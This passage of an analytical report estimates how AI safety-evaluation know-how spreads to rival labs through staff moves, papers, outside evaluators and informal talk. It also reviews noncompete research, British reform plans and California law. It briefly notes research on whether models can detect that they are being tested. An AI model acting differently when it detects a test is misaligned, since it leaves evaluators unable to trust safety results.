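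Patents also leave out most of the inventory. Nobody patents the fact that a model finished a simulated network attack, or that four months of work on a tool produced nothing useful. An evaluator could pass on either fact without leaving a document for an economist to count. When a company does patent something, the application may take years to appear, and by then most evaluation know-how is out of date. Patent examiners also add some citations themselves, so a citation does not prove that the inventor knew of the earlier work.

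The studies strongly suggest that researchers take some know-how with them when they change jobs, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how much evaluators take.

### Papers, system cards, outside evaluators and talk

A rival may learn the same thing without hiring anyone. The easiest way is to read what labs publish, which includes papers and, usually, a system card with each model release that describes the model and its safety tests. UK AISI also gives away some of its tools, including Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did, and optstop, which is meant to save computing power in evaluations.

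Publication reaches every rival at once, and attackers too. But the publisher chooses when to publish and can leave out the details that a departing evaluator remembers.

Outside evaluators see more because they can work with several developers' models. NIST, the American institute's parent agency, announced that the institute had agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to have access to their major new models before and after release. The institute later signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. One group of government testers may now work with models from five competitors.

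Some of this know-how is shared deliberately. According to *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement for the Model Transparency team at the British institute AISI, the team shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The team studies, among other things, whether models can detect that they are being tested, which would make any lab's evaluations less reliable. A rival that receives such a finding from AISI does not need to hire the researcher who made it.

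Outside evaluators can learn things at a lab that the lab doesn't let them publish. METR recently studied how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes METR's statement that some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk do not appear in the public version. Anthropic had redacted those findings, but the METR staff who did the work still know them, and METR also works with Anthropic's competitors.

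Know-how can also reach rivals through ordinary conversation. Axios describes the leading labs as a closely connected ecosystem whose companies invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire from the same small pool. Former colleagues presumably stay in touch. Nobody records these conversations, so the amount of hazardous know-how that passes through them is unknown.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be even to agree on what counts as improper communication. The company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had been its main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. A second researcher, Mikita Balesni, thought the company was implying that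 he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies having done so. OpenAI says its investigation found that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. Neither side has published exactly what anyone said to METR, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone shared hazardous information.

| Route | Who receives the know-how | How soon | What the lab controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and system cards | Everyone, including attackers | Months, or never | Content and timing |
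| Outside evaluators | The evaluators, then perhaps other labs | Sometimes before release | Access and publication, but not memory |
| Informal talk | A few people at a time | At once | Very little |
| Job moves | One new employer | Days, in California | Files, but not memory |

A job move differs from the other routes mainly because contact lasts longer. A new colleague can answer questions every day, including ones she could not have foreseen when she left her old job. An outside evaluator might spend only a week with a model, and a conversation at a conference might last ten minutes. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) similarly notes that star researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, which their papers and code don't contain.

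### When a job move outruns a paper

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of research and imposed a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) gives more of the wording, which limits the embargo to "strategic" papers. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

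Suppose a lab in California adopted the same rule, and one of its researchers finished a paper on 1 March, which would then be embargoed until 1 September. If she resigned on 1 April and joined a rival a week later, she would work there for nearly five months before the paper could be published. She would still owe her old employer confidentiality, but the rival would have the person who understood the work best. At DeepMind, a noncompete of the six to twelve months that Fortune (2025) describes would keep her from joining the rival until after the paper came out.

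An embargo only delays publication, but some work may never be published, and a researcher who changes jobs could then give a rival knowledge it would never get from a paper. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions that DeepMind reportedly held back results that showed Google's models doing worse and results that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. The second kind complicates the case for stopping all transfer, because if a DeepMind researcher who knew of such a weakness joined OpenAI and got it fixed, the public would be safer, though DeepMind would lose an advantage.

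Holding papers back may also cause some of the departures. Carlini gave it as his reason for leaving, and Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its tighter publication rules. This is fairly weak evidence about the workforce as a whole, since current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. But a researcher who cares about publishing and can't has one more reason to leave, and will still remember the unpublished work.

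### A rough estimate

If 15 per cent of a lab's evaluators leave each year, and 60 per cent of those join one of three main rivals, each evaluator has a 9 per cent chance of moving to one of those rivals within a year. The 15 per cent figure is an assumption. The 60 per cent figure is Zeki's for DeepMind, and applying it to evaluators at another lab is also an assumption.

Now suppose that *k* people know a particular fact. Each has a 91 per cent chance of not moving to one of the rivals. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them moves is 0.91 multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance that at least one does is

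1 − 0.91^*k*.

If 3 people know something, the chance that at least one of them will be working for a competitor within a year is about 25 per cent. The chance rises to about 61 per cent for 10 people and 99 per cent for 50.

The 15 per cent is a guess, but retention figures give a rough check on it. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports data from SignalFire, an investment firm, on people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years after being hired, 80 per cent were still at the same company at Anthropic, 78 at DeepMind, 67 at OpenAI and 64 at Meta. If the same proportion left in each of the two years, the yearly loss was about 11 per cent at Anthropic, 12 at DeepMind, 18 at OpenAI and 20 at Meta. These cohorts are old and include all employees.

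SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts attrition lower, at about 9 per cent for engineers at twelve large technology companies. The twelve include Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff probably have more job offers.

Zeki's data provide another check on the departure rate. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by roughly 97 per cent a year, so a team of 100 would grow to 197 in a year. At 5.7 hires per departure, the team would gain a net 4.7 people for each person who left, so a gain of 97 implies about 21 departures. That is around 14 per cent of the team's average size of about 150 over the year. The same calculation for Anthropic, with growth of 152 per cent and 22 hires per departure, gives about 4 per cent. Both results are very approximate because they assume that the long-run growth rates held in 2025, when Zeki measured the hiring ratios.

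The team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a real example of a group with shared specialised knowledge. Its 2021 paper named 29 authors, 13 of whom had left DeepMind by August 2026, according to Zeki. At a constant rate over about five years, that is a loss of 11 per cent a year. An annual loss of 15 per cent therefore looks plausible for OpenAI and somewhat high for Anthropic.

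The share who join rivals is harder to check, and it differs between labs. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. A secret is therefore much more likely to reach Anthropic through a hire from OpenAI than the reverse. Safety staff may also be less inclined than other researchers to join a competitor, since Benton went to METR and Irving to a government institute and then a non-profit. Their share might be closer to thirty per cent, though a few well-known cases are a poor basis for any percentage.

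| Leave each year | Of these, join main rivals | Yearly chance for each holder | At least one of 3 | At least one of 10 | At least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30% (assumed) | 1.2% | 4% | 11% | 45% |
| 9% | 60% | 5.4% | 15% | 43% | 94% |
| 15% (assumed) | 60% | 9% | 25% | 61% | 99% |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 32% | 72% | Over 99% |

The number of holders matters at least as much as the rates. Going from 3 holders to 50 makes an unlikely event nearly certain in two of the four rows, and comes close to doing so in a third row. It is also the only input that a lab can estimate for itself, by asking its staff who knows what.

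The length of time the knowledge stays useful has the same effect as the number of holders. Over *t* years the chance becomes 1 − 0.91^(*kt*), so ten holders for six months are equivalent to five holders for a year. The chance passes one half between seven and eight holder-years (*kt*). If ten people know the contents of a paper under a six-month embargo, the chance that at least one of them moves to a main rival before publication is about 38 per cent.

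Ruth's inventory shows how much this changes the ranking. If ten people know that the unreleased model finished the simulated attack, and the lab will publish the result in two months, the chance that one of them moves to a main rival before then is about 15 per cent. For the weakness in the safety filter, which the lab can fix in three weeks, the chance is about 5 per cent. But if only three people have the skill of choosing good tests, and it stays useful for two years, the chance is 43 per cent.

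### Why departures come in groups

The formula assumes that people decide separately whether to leave, but they often leave together because they share managers and grievances and trust one another's judgement about where to go. A major departure can set off others, and one or two important hires can help a lab recruit more, as Axios notes.

John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers followed shortly afterwards. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab lost Barret Zoph to OpenAI, and the next day at least two more of its researchers were reported to be leaving, one of them also for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Sometimes a whole team moves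 at once, as when Nvidia hired the people behind the start-up Essential AI.

Labs keep reorganising their safety teams, which gives staff another reason to leave in groups. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety with research, and describes this as the latest of many safety departures and disbanded teams. An evaluator who has just lost her manager and her team is more likely to answer a recruiter's message. Anthropic was founded after an earlier and larger group departure. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other researchers left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they feared that it was putting commercial success before safety (Fortune, 2025).

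Clustering lowers the chance that anyone moves in a given year but raises the average number who move in years when someone does. Suppose one year in five is a bad one, in which each of ten holders has a 33 per cent chance of going to a main rival, and in other years the chance is 3 per cent. The average is still 9 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the ten moves in a given year falls from 61 per cent to about 41 per cent, because most years are quiet. In a bad year that chance is 98 per cent, and on average more than three of the ten go.

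Departures do more harm to a lab when several people leave for the same rival, because they can fill the gaps in one another's knowledge. A lab that relies on the simple formula would therefore slightly overestimate the risk in ordinary years and greatly underestimate it when a team breaks up.

### From opportunity to disclosure

The 61 per cent estimate is the chance that a holder joins a rival, but the rival may still not learn the secret. Most people who move probably intend to keep their promises, some will work on something unrelated, and some will find that the new employer already knows what they know. If its inputs are right, the estimate is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the secret reaches those rivals through a direct move in that year. It does not cover the other routes, or a holder who spends some months at a start-up before joining a rival.

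Disclosure, unlike opportunity, also depends on *q*, the chance that a holder who moves passes the secret to a rival that did not have it. The yearly chance of disclosure is then 1 − (1 − 0.09*q*)^*k*, where *k* is the number of holders. With ten holders, this is about 9 per cent if *q* is one in ten and about 37 per cent if *q* is one half.

Nobody seems to have measured *q* for evaluators, and it surely varies between entries in the inventory. It should be low for a confidential test suite, because someone would have to copy the suite deliberately, which may leave a trace in the logs. A bare result is easier to reveal by accident, even for someone trying to be careful. For a skill such as diagnosing failed runs, *q* must be close to one at any lab that doesn't already have it, because the new employer is paying the evaluator to use that skill.

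## Judging whether a noncompete would slow it

Suppose California began to enforce noncompetes and every lab there added a one-year noncompete to its evaluators' contracts. Some evaluators who would have joined a rival would stay where they were, some would take a job the contract did not cover, and the rest would wait out the year and join the rival anyway, with knowledge that was a year older. So the effect depends on how many moves the contracts prevent and how quickly the knowledge goes out of date. Economists have decent evidence on the number of moves, though none of it comes from AI evaluators. Nobody has measured how quickly evaluation know-how loses its value, but the effect of a delay is simple to calculate from an assumed rate.

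### A legal explanation for Silicon Valley

In the 1970s the two main centres of American electronics were Silicon Valley and Route 128, a belt of technology companies around Boston. By the 1990s Silicon Valley was well ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) attributed this largely to culture, because Californian engineers changed jobs freely and shared ideas while Boston's companies prized loyalty and kept their work in-house.

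Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that the difference in culture arose because Massachusetts enforced reasonable noncompetes and California did not. An engineer in Boston who wanted to join a competitor might have to wait a year or two, and by then much of what she knew would be obsolete, whereas a Californian engineer could start at once. Trade-secret law was a poor substitute for a noncompete because the old employer had to show that someone had misused a particular secret.

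Gilson also explained why companies would not have adopted California's rule on their own. Each wants to hire its competitors' engineers and keep its own, so none wants to be the first to give up noncompetes, even if all of them would gain from a freer flow of people. A ban binds every company at once. Koopman (2026) reports in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* that a group of British technology founders made the same case in an open letter in September 2026, calling labour mobility "a classic collective action problem".

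Gilson's argument rests on one comparison, which weakens it because the two regions differed in many other ways. Boston's companies, for example, had invested heavily in minicomputers just before personal computers replaced those machines. Gilson showed that the law could explain the job-hopping, but he did not measure how often people changed jobs.

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) measured how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers between 1994 and 2001. They used a monthly government survey that asks people whether they still work for the same employer as the month before. Living in Silicon Valley added about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of changing employer in a given month, which put mobility there as much as 40 per cent above the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often.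 This fits Gilson's theory, because they worked under the same state law but did not necessarily share Silicon Valley's culture.

But California's ban covers nearly every trade, and the study found that, outside computing, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans. This may be because changing jobs is especially rewarding in computing, where companies make parts that have to work together and can quickly use a good idea from elsewhere. That would probably apply to AI too. The study still can't separate the effect of the law from anything else that makes Californian computer companies unusual.

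### What happened when the law changed

A better test is to find a place that changed its law and see what people did next. Michigan changed its law in 1985, apparently by accident, when its legislature passed an antitrust act that replaced several older statutes, including one that had banned noncompetes since 1905. Nobody seems to have discussed that part of the change beforehand, so employers who were already losing staff are unlikely to have lobbied for it.

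Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. They compared Michigan before and after 1985 with other states that did not enforce noncompetes. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 per cent relative to those states. It fell more sharply for inventors in narrow fields or with skills specific to their employer, probably because most of a specialist's potential employers are competitors. Evaluators are specialists of this kind, so noncompetes may reduce their mobility by more than 8 per cent.

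The main objection is that patents record careers incompletely. A move appears only if the inventor patents something both before and after it, and the date can be off by years. Michigan's economy also depended on car makers, which were going through a separate upheaval. The study adjusted for this, but such adjustments are never perfect. Michigan is still the closest precedent for this question because it went from banning noncompetes to enforcing them.

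Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that the ban raised these workers' mobility by about 11 per cent and the pay of new hires by about 4 per cent. The estimate covers a relevant group of workers and a recent period. However, Hawaii's technology sector is small and isolated, so workers have few other local employers to move to. A ban could easily have a larger effect in San Francisco, where rival labs may be close by.

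These effects can be applied to the earlier estimate of how often know-how has a chance to reach a rival. If a ban raises mobility by 11 per cent, enforcement should lower it by about 10 per cent. An evaluator's yearly chance of moving to a main rival would then fall from 9 per cent to 8.1, and the chance that at least one of ten holders moves would fall from 61 per cent to 57, differences a lab would hardly notice.

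That is probably too pessimistic, because both studies average over everyone in the affected group, including people who never signed a noncompete. If only half of Hawaii's technology workers had one, the effect on them would be roughly twice the average. Doubling the fall to 20 per cent brings the 61 per cent down to about 53, which is still more likely than not.

### Fewer moves and fewer inventions

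Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied how innovation responded to every change in how strictly American states enforced noncompetes between 1991 and 2014. In theory, stricter enforcement could increase innovation, because companies may spend more on research if their staff can't take the results to a competitor, or reduce it, because ideas spread more slowly when people move less. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement led to 16 to 19 per cent fewer patents over the following ten years, with each patent weighted by how often later ones cited it. Listed companies invested more where enforcement was stricter, but they still produced less innovation.

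The effect is surprisingly large compared with the modest changes in mobility in Michigan and Hawaii. One explanation is that an idea can spread well beyond the first company that hires its inventor. Another is that patents partly substitute for secrecy. A company that can stop its engineers from joining competitors has less need to patent what they invent, so its patents may fall by more than its inventions do. Weighting patents by citations corrects for worthless ones, but not for valuable inventions that a company keeps secret.

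The study measures invention of every kind, so the slowdown would apply to safety techniques as well as to the hazardous know-how that a lab might be glad to see spread more slowly. The slowdown also plays out over ten years, which is a long time in AI.

### Terms that deter without a court

A noncompete can keep people in their jobs even where courts would not enforce it. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, analysed a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Those with noncompetes were less likely to change employer, and more likely to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforced the terms. Workers with noncompetes searched for work and received offers about as often as other workers. But about 40 per cent of those who had an offer from a competitor said they had turned it down partly because of the noncompete.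 Those who expected their employer to sue were more likely to have turned one down.

This compares people who signed a noncompete with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Someone who plans to stay for years has less reason to object to a noncompete and would have moved less anyway. The workers' own explanations make it harder to dismiss the whole effect as coincidence, though people aren't always right about why they turned down a job.

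The British government also worries that employees comply with terms that courts would throw out, according to *Restrictive covenants and reform*, a summary by the law firm Ward Hadaway. Uncertainty about the law can also lead employees to comply. The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026) describes how Damien Couture, a trader in London, had already served twelve months' notice when his old firm, Jump Trading, sued to hold him to a further noncompete of up to a year. He settled and kept his new job after spending almost £1 million on lawyers. A colleague who heard about that might well decide to sit out the year, whatever the chances of winning.

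Some Californian employers still put noncompetes in their contracts, according to The Irish Times. State law now forbids this, and a lab would gain little from it anyway, because the clauses work best as a deterrent on people who don't know the law. A researcher with an offer from a large rival will hear from its recruiters and lawyers that the clause is void, probably on the first call.

Knowing the law may not fully remove the fear. In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind staff in Britain protested against a different kind of term, a lifetime ban on criticising the company. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* quotes one employee who doubted the term was enforceable but thought it would intimidate colleagues anyway.

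### DeepMind's noncompetes in London

DeepMind is the only leading lab known to use noncompetes on a large part of its research staff. Its noncompetes became a public issue on 26 March 2025, when Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who was by then a vice president at Microsoft, posted about them on X. He wrote that every week a DeepMind employee contacted him "in despair" about how to escape a notice period or a noncompete. He called the contracts an abuse of power and told people not to sign them. De Freitas was recruiting for a competitor, and he mentioned that some of these employees were asking him for jobs.

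According to TechSpot, former employees then told Business Insider that the year-long restrictions were for senior researchers, while researchers and engineers without management duties often faced six-month restrictions if they worked on important projects such as Gemini, Google's main family of models.

British contracts can delay a move through a notice period or a noncompete, and press reports tend to conflate the two. An employee who resigns must serve a notice period, and the employer can put her on paid garden leave for part or all of it. A noncompete starts when the employment ends and, in Britain, is usually unpaid. Couture had both, one after the other. The total length matters for containing know-how, but a researcher who depends on her salary will care a great deal about which kind of delay she faces.

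The former DeepMind staff complained mostly about lost opportunities. Start-ups would not hold a job open for months, and one person asked who would want to sign someone who couldn't start for a year, which is "forever in AI". Some considered moving to California to escape the restriction. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and it used noncompetes "selectively" because the work was sensitive. It did not say how many people had noncompetes or how often it had waived or shortened them.

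At least one later departure involved a much shorter wait. Edward Hughes had three months of garden leave when he left DeepMind to co-found Inherent, a London AI start-up that later organised the founders' letter. He still found that too long, telling The Irish Times that it was like buying a great striker and leaving him on the bench while the other teams play.

The better-known departures are of little help in judging whether noncompetes slow researchers' moves. When John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic, he said he would join "after taking some time to recharge", according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. That could describe either a fortnight's holiday or a year of garden leave. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found his own company in London, Ineffable Intelligence. Neither man has said publicly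 whether a noncompete applied to him or whether Google waived it.

The restrictions have clearly not kept people at DeepMind, since three rivals hired most of its recent leavers, according to Zeki's figures. But nobody knows how many more would have left without the restrictions. Zeki counts staff worldwide, so its leavers include people in California who never had an enforceable noncompete. The figures Nolan reports also don't show how long each person waited between jobs, which is what a noncompete is supposed to change. A useful test would compare that gap for leavers in London and California, then check whether the Londoners were less likely to end up at a rival. Public career profiles might be good enough for this, although someone on garden leave may not update their profile until the leave ends.

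### Britain's plans to restrict them

DeepMind may not be able to use these terms for much longer. English courts currently enforce a noncompete only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information. *UK Non-Competes* (2026), a review from the end of November by the law firm Goodwin Procter, explains that there is no maximum length, no minimum salary and no general duty to pay the person during the restriction. It also gives the best legal argument for having noncompetes, which is that sensitive knowledge is hard to separate from a person's experience.

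On 9 October 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to legislate so that noncompetes would "no longer be a barrier to hiring" for promising start-ups and growing companies. He called it a "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector", after the 1995 judgment that let footballers change clubs freely when their contracts ran out (Mishcon de Reya, *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses*, 2026). In the Budget of 28 October, the government repeated the promise and said the change would apply across the economy. It plans another consultation and intends to set out its detailed position early in 2027.

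A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) notes that, as of late November, the government had not chosen between a ban, a cap on length and a salary threshold, and had not said when the law would start or whether it would affect existing contracts. Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) suggests that the reform may not happen. Ministers looked at noncompetes in 2016 and dropped the subject after a reshuffle. They announced a three-month cap in 2023 but lost the next election before legislating.

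The options would have very different effects on an AI lab. A ban that applied only below a certain salary would probably leave DeepMind's researchers bound, because they earn far more than any likely threshold. A three-month cap would cut the longest restrictions from twelve months to three. Another option in the government's working paper, a shorter cap for larger employers, would presumably constrain Google more than the start-ups its staff leave to join.

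Any of these could push employers towards longer notice periods, which have much the same effect on a departing researcher. Some employers already switched after the 2023 announcement. The founders anticipated this and asked the government to restrict long notice and garden leave as well. The coming consultation will look at "the wider use of restrictive practices", and A&O Shearman thinks notice and garden leave are the obvious candidates. If the government limited all these practices, a lab in London would be in much the same position as one in San Francisco.

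### What a delay is worth

Suppose a piece of know-how loses half its value to a rival every *h* months, because of new models, publications and the rival's own work. If a noncompete keeps the holder away for *d* months, the share of the value left when she arrives is

2^(−*d*/*h*).

If the know-how has a half-life of six months, a twelve-month delay lasts two half-lives and leaves 25 per cent of its value. If the half-life is 36 months, the same delay lasts a third of a half-life and leaves 79 per cent. The formula also works if the know-how helps the rival every month and the monthly benefit halves at the same rate. Missing the first *d* months then leaves the same share of the total benefit.

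The half-lives in the table are assumptions chosen to fit the earlier estimates of how quickly each kind of evaluation know-how goes out of date.

| Type of know-how | Assumed half-life | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings for a model that is about to be replaced | 2 months | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| Which approaches failed on current models | 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
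| Private test tasks | 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| Judgement about which tests matter | 36 months | 94% | 89% | 79% |

Delay protects an unpublished result even better than the table suggests, because the result stays valuable until the lab publishes it or a public model does the same thing, and then loses almost all its value at once. Ruth's old lab, for example, will publish the result of the simulated network attack in two months. A three-month noncompete would keep her from joining the rival until after publication, and extending it to a year would not protect that result any further.

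Skill is different because no single event makes it obsolete. Ruth learned to work out why a run failed by watching runs fail for two years, and most of that skill will carry over to future models. A rival could build up the same skill in its own staff, but that takes time too. Know-how falls to a tenth of its value after about 3.3 half-lives, which is 20 months for knowledge that halves in value every six months and ten years for a skill that halves every three years. Even after a four-year noncompete, which Florida now allows, such a skill would keep about 40 per cent of its value.

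Couture, who was on the other side of a lawsuit, came to a similar view. He thinks noncompetes are fine for up to a year, but that after a certain point, what a person still remembers is skill and experience, which is too imprecise to count as confidential. In terms of the formula, this is when the facts have decayed but the skill remains.

A long wait may also erode some of the skill. The Irish Times mentions that people who sit out a noncompete can fall behind their peers, especially in fast-growing fields. An evaluator who spent 2026 on garden leave would have missed several generations of models. She would probably catch up in weeks, though. Her being out of practice also wouldn't benefit the public, since she would need the same skill to run good safety tests.

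If an enforceable one-year noncompete prevented 10 per cent of moves and delayed the rest by a year, rivals would receive about 23 per cent as much value as they do now from know-how with a six-month half-life, and about 71 per cent as much from a skill with a three-year half-life. In the first case, nearly all of the reduction comes from the delay rather than from the moves prevented.

The calculation uses the value of knowledge to a rival as a measure of its danger, but the two can differ. A noncompete would temporarily stop Ruth from taking what she knows about a weakness in her old lab's safety filter to a rival, but a rival is not the party most likely to misuse it.

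### Where people go instead

A noncompete can also change where someone goes. Marx (2011), in *The Firm Strikes Back*, interviewed inventors in the speech-recognition industry and surveyed engineers more widely. He found that people bound by noncompetes often left their field for a time to avoid a lawsuit, which he calls a career detour. *Regional Disadvantage?* by Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that after Michigan began to enforce noncompetes, its inventors became more likely to move to states that did not, especially the inventors whose work other inventors cited most. The DeepMind staff who considered moving to California also hoped to avoid enforcement.

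Employers that can't wait out a noncompete may also hire elsewhere. Jacomo Corbo, who founded the British start-up PhysicsX, told The Irish Times that negotiating over one recruit's 15-month noncompete had made him think about hiring more people in America. A rival lab that did the same would still get an experienced evaluator, but from a different lab. London's noncompetes may therefore cause more of the know-how to come from companies whose staff are free to leave, without reducing the total by much.

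Noncompetes do least to restrict people who leave for an organisation that isn't a competitor. Greg Wilk, chief technology officer of the energy start-up Fuse, originally had an 18-month noncompete but ended up with six months of garden leave because he was changing industry. A lab would presumably be at least as lenient with an evaluator joining a university, and might have no legal grounds to object. Joe Benton's move to METR is another example of someone leaving for a non-competitor. Most of these moves are good for the public, but some of the organisations may have poor security, and a noncompete would not stop an evaluator from joining them.

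A noncompete also doesn't restrict conversation. Ruth could spend a year on garden leave, fully paid and forbidden to work, and still have lunch every week with a friend at the rival lab. If she mentioned the simulated attack, she would break her confidentiality agreement, but she would have signed one in California too.

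## Finding what California law forbids and permits

A short noncompete would be enough to protect the result of the simulated attack, so Ruth's lab in San Francisco might ask its lawyer for one. It would last three months, pay Ruth her full salary throughout, and bar her only from testing models for hacking ability at three named rivals. Although she could take any other job, even at those three companies, the lawyer would have to say no.

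### No exception for narrow restraints

The leading case is *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 2008. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen hired Raymond Edwards as a tax manager in Los Angeles in 1997, on condition that he sign a fairly narrow noncompete. After leaving, Edwards could join another firm, but for 18 months he could not do the same kind of work for clients he had served in his last 18 months at Andersen. For 12 months he could not solicit any client of his old office.

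Andersen began selling off its business in 2002, after the federal government indicted it in the Enron investigation. A subsidiary of the bank HSBC arranged to buy part of the tax practice and offered Edwards a job. Andersen would release him from the noncompete only if he signed a document that, among other things, gave up "any and all" claims against the firm. He refused, Andersen dismissed him, and HSBC withdrew its offer.

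The trial court upheld the noncompete because it was narrowly drawn and left Edwards free to practise his profession. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employee's noncompete is void unless it fits an exception in the statute. *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP*, a summary by GMSR, the law firm that represented Edwards, explains that federal courts had been allowing narrow restraints under California law and that the Supreme Court said they were wrong.

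The legislature has since written the decision into section 16600, and no other point in this area of law is as settled. The text published by Counsel Stack, in force since January 2024, requires courts to void a noncompete in an employment contract "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless an exception applies. So Ruth's three-month clause would be void, even with full pay.

The same amendment extends section 16600 to contracts that the restrained person never signed. If two labs agreed not to hire each other's evaluators for six months after they left, the evaluators could argue that the agreement was void even though they were not parties to it. The agreement would also raise antitrust questions, whatever the labs' reasons for making it.

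### From void to unlawful

After *Edwards*, an employer already took some risk by relying on a void clause. *Noncompetes Are D.O.A. In Calif* (2008), a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, notes that a former employee who loses a job because of such a clause may be able to sue for interference with their prospects. But an employer faced little risk if it only put the clause in a contract and hoped nobody would check whether it was valid.

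Two laws that took effect in January 2024 changed that. *Business and Professions Code section 16600.1* makes it unlawful even to include a void noncompete in an employment contract, and treats doing so as unfair competition. Employers had until 14 February 2024 to write individually to current staff, and to anyone who had worked for them after 1 January 2022, to tell them that any such clause was void.

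The other law, section 16600.5, comes from *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023). It lets current, former and prospective employees sue for an injunction, their actual losses, or both. An employee who wins can recover reasonable legal fees, which makes it practical to sue over a clause that has not yet cost much. The legislators said that frivolous lawsuits over noncompetes were discouraging people from changing jobs.

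Section 16600.5 also makes a void noncompete unenforceable in California courts wherever the employee signed it, and bars an employer from trying to enforce it even if the whole job was outside the state. As written, the section would release a Google DeepMind researcher from a London noncompete as soon as a San Francisco lab hired her.

In practice, the outcome would depend on where DeepMind sued. A California court would probably refuse to enforce the noncompete, but a London court would have no duty to follow a California statute. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) qualifies its description of the effect on people who move to California with "if this law is upheld by courts". The committee that drafted the 2024 laws conceded that California could not dictate to courts outside its jurisdiction.

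### Making it expensive to leave

A lab that can't stop Ruth from leaving might instead require her to repay a large bonus if she resigns, or charge her for the cost of finding a replacement. Since 1 January 2026, section 16608 has banned most new terms of this kind.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025), which created the section, bars employers from using contract terms that, because a job has ended, require the worker to pay a debt, let the employer start or resume collecting one, or impose a penalty, fee or cost. Penalties include charges for retraining, lost profit and visa costs. Without this rule, a researcher from abroad might owe her lab thousands of dollars for sponsoring her visa when her job ends.

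The law makes an exception for signing bonuses. The lab must put the repayment terms in a separate agreement and give the new hire at least five business days to consult a lawyer. It must also let her take the money at the end of the retention period instead, with nothing to repay. That period can last no more than two years, and what she owes must carry no interest and shrink in proportion to the time she has stayed. She owes nothing if the lab dismisses her for any reason other than misconduct.

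If Ruth received a $200,000 signing bonus on her first day, with a two-year retention period, and resigned after 18 months, her lab could ask her to repay at most $50,000. A rival that badly wanted her could cover that with its own signing bonus.

The exception covers only payments "at the outset of employment". A lab probably can't pay an evaluator a retention bonus in advance in her third year and reclaim it if she leaves. It can promise to pay her the bonus after she has stayed for an agreed period, because then she has nothing to repay.

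| What the lab pays for | Can it reclaim the money if she resigns? |
|---|---|
| Signing bonus | Yes, on the conditions above |
| Retention bonus paid in advance to existing staff | Probably not |
| Retention bonus paid at the end of the period | Nothing to reclaim, since she must stay to receive it |
| Visa costs | No |
| Tuition for an optional, transferable degree | Yes, under a separate contract and in proportion to time left |
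| Recruiting and training her replacement | No |

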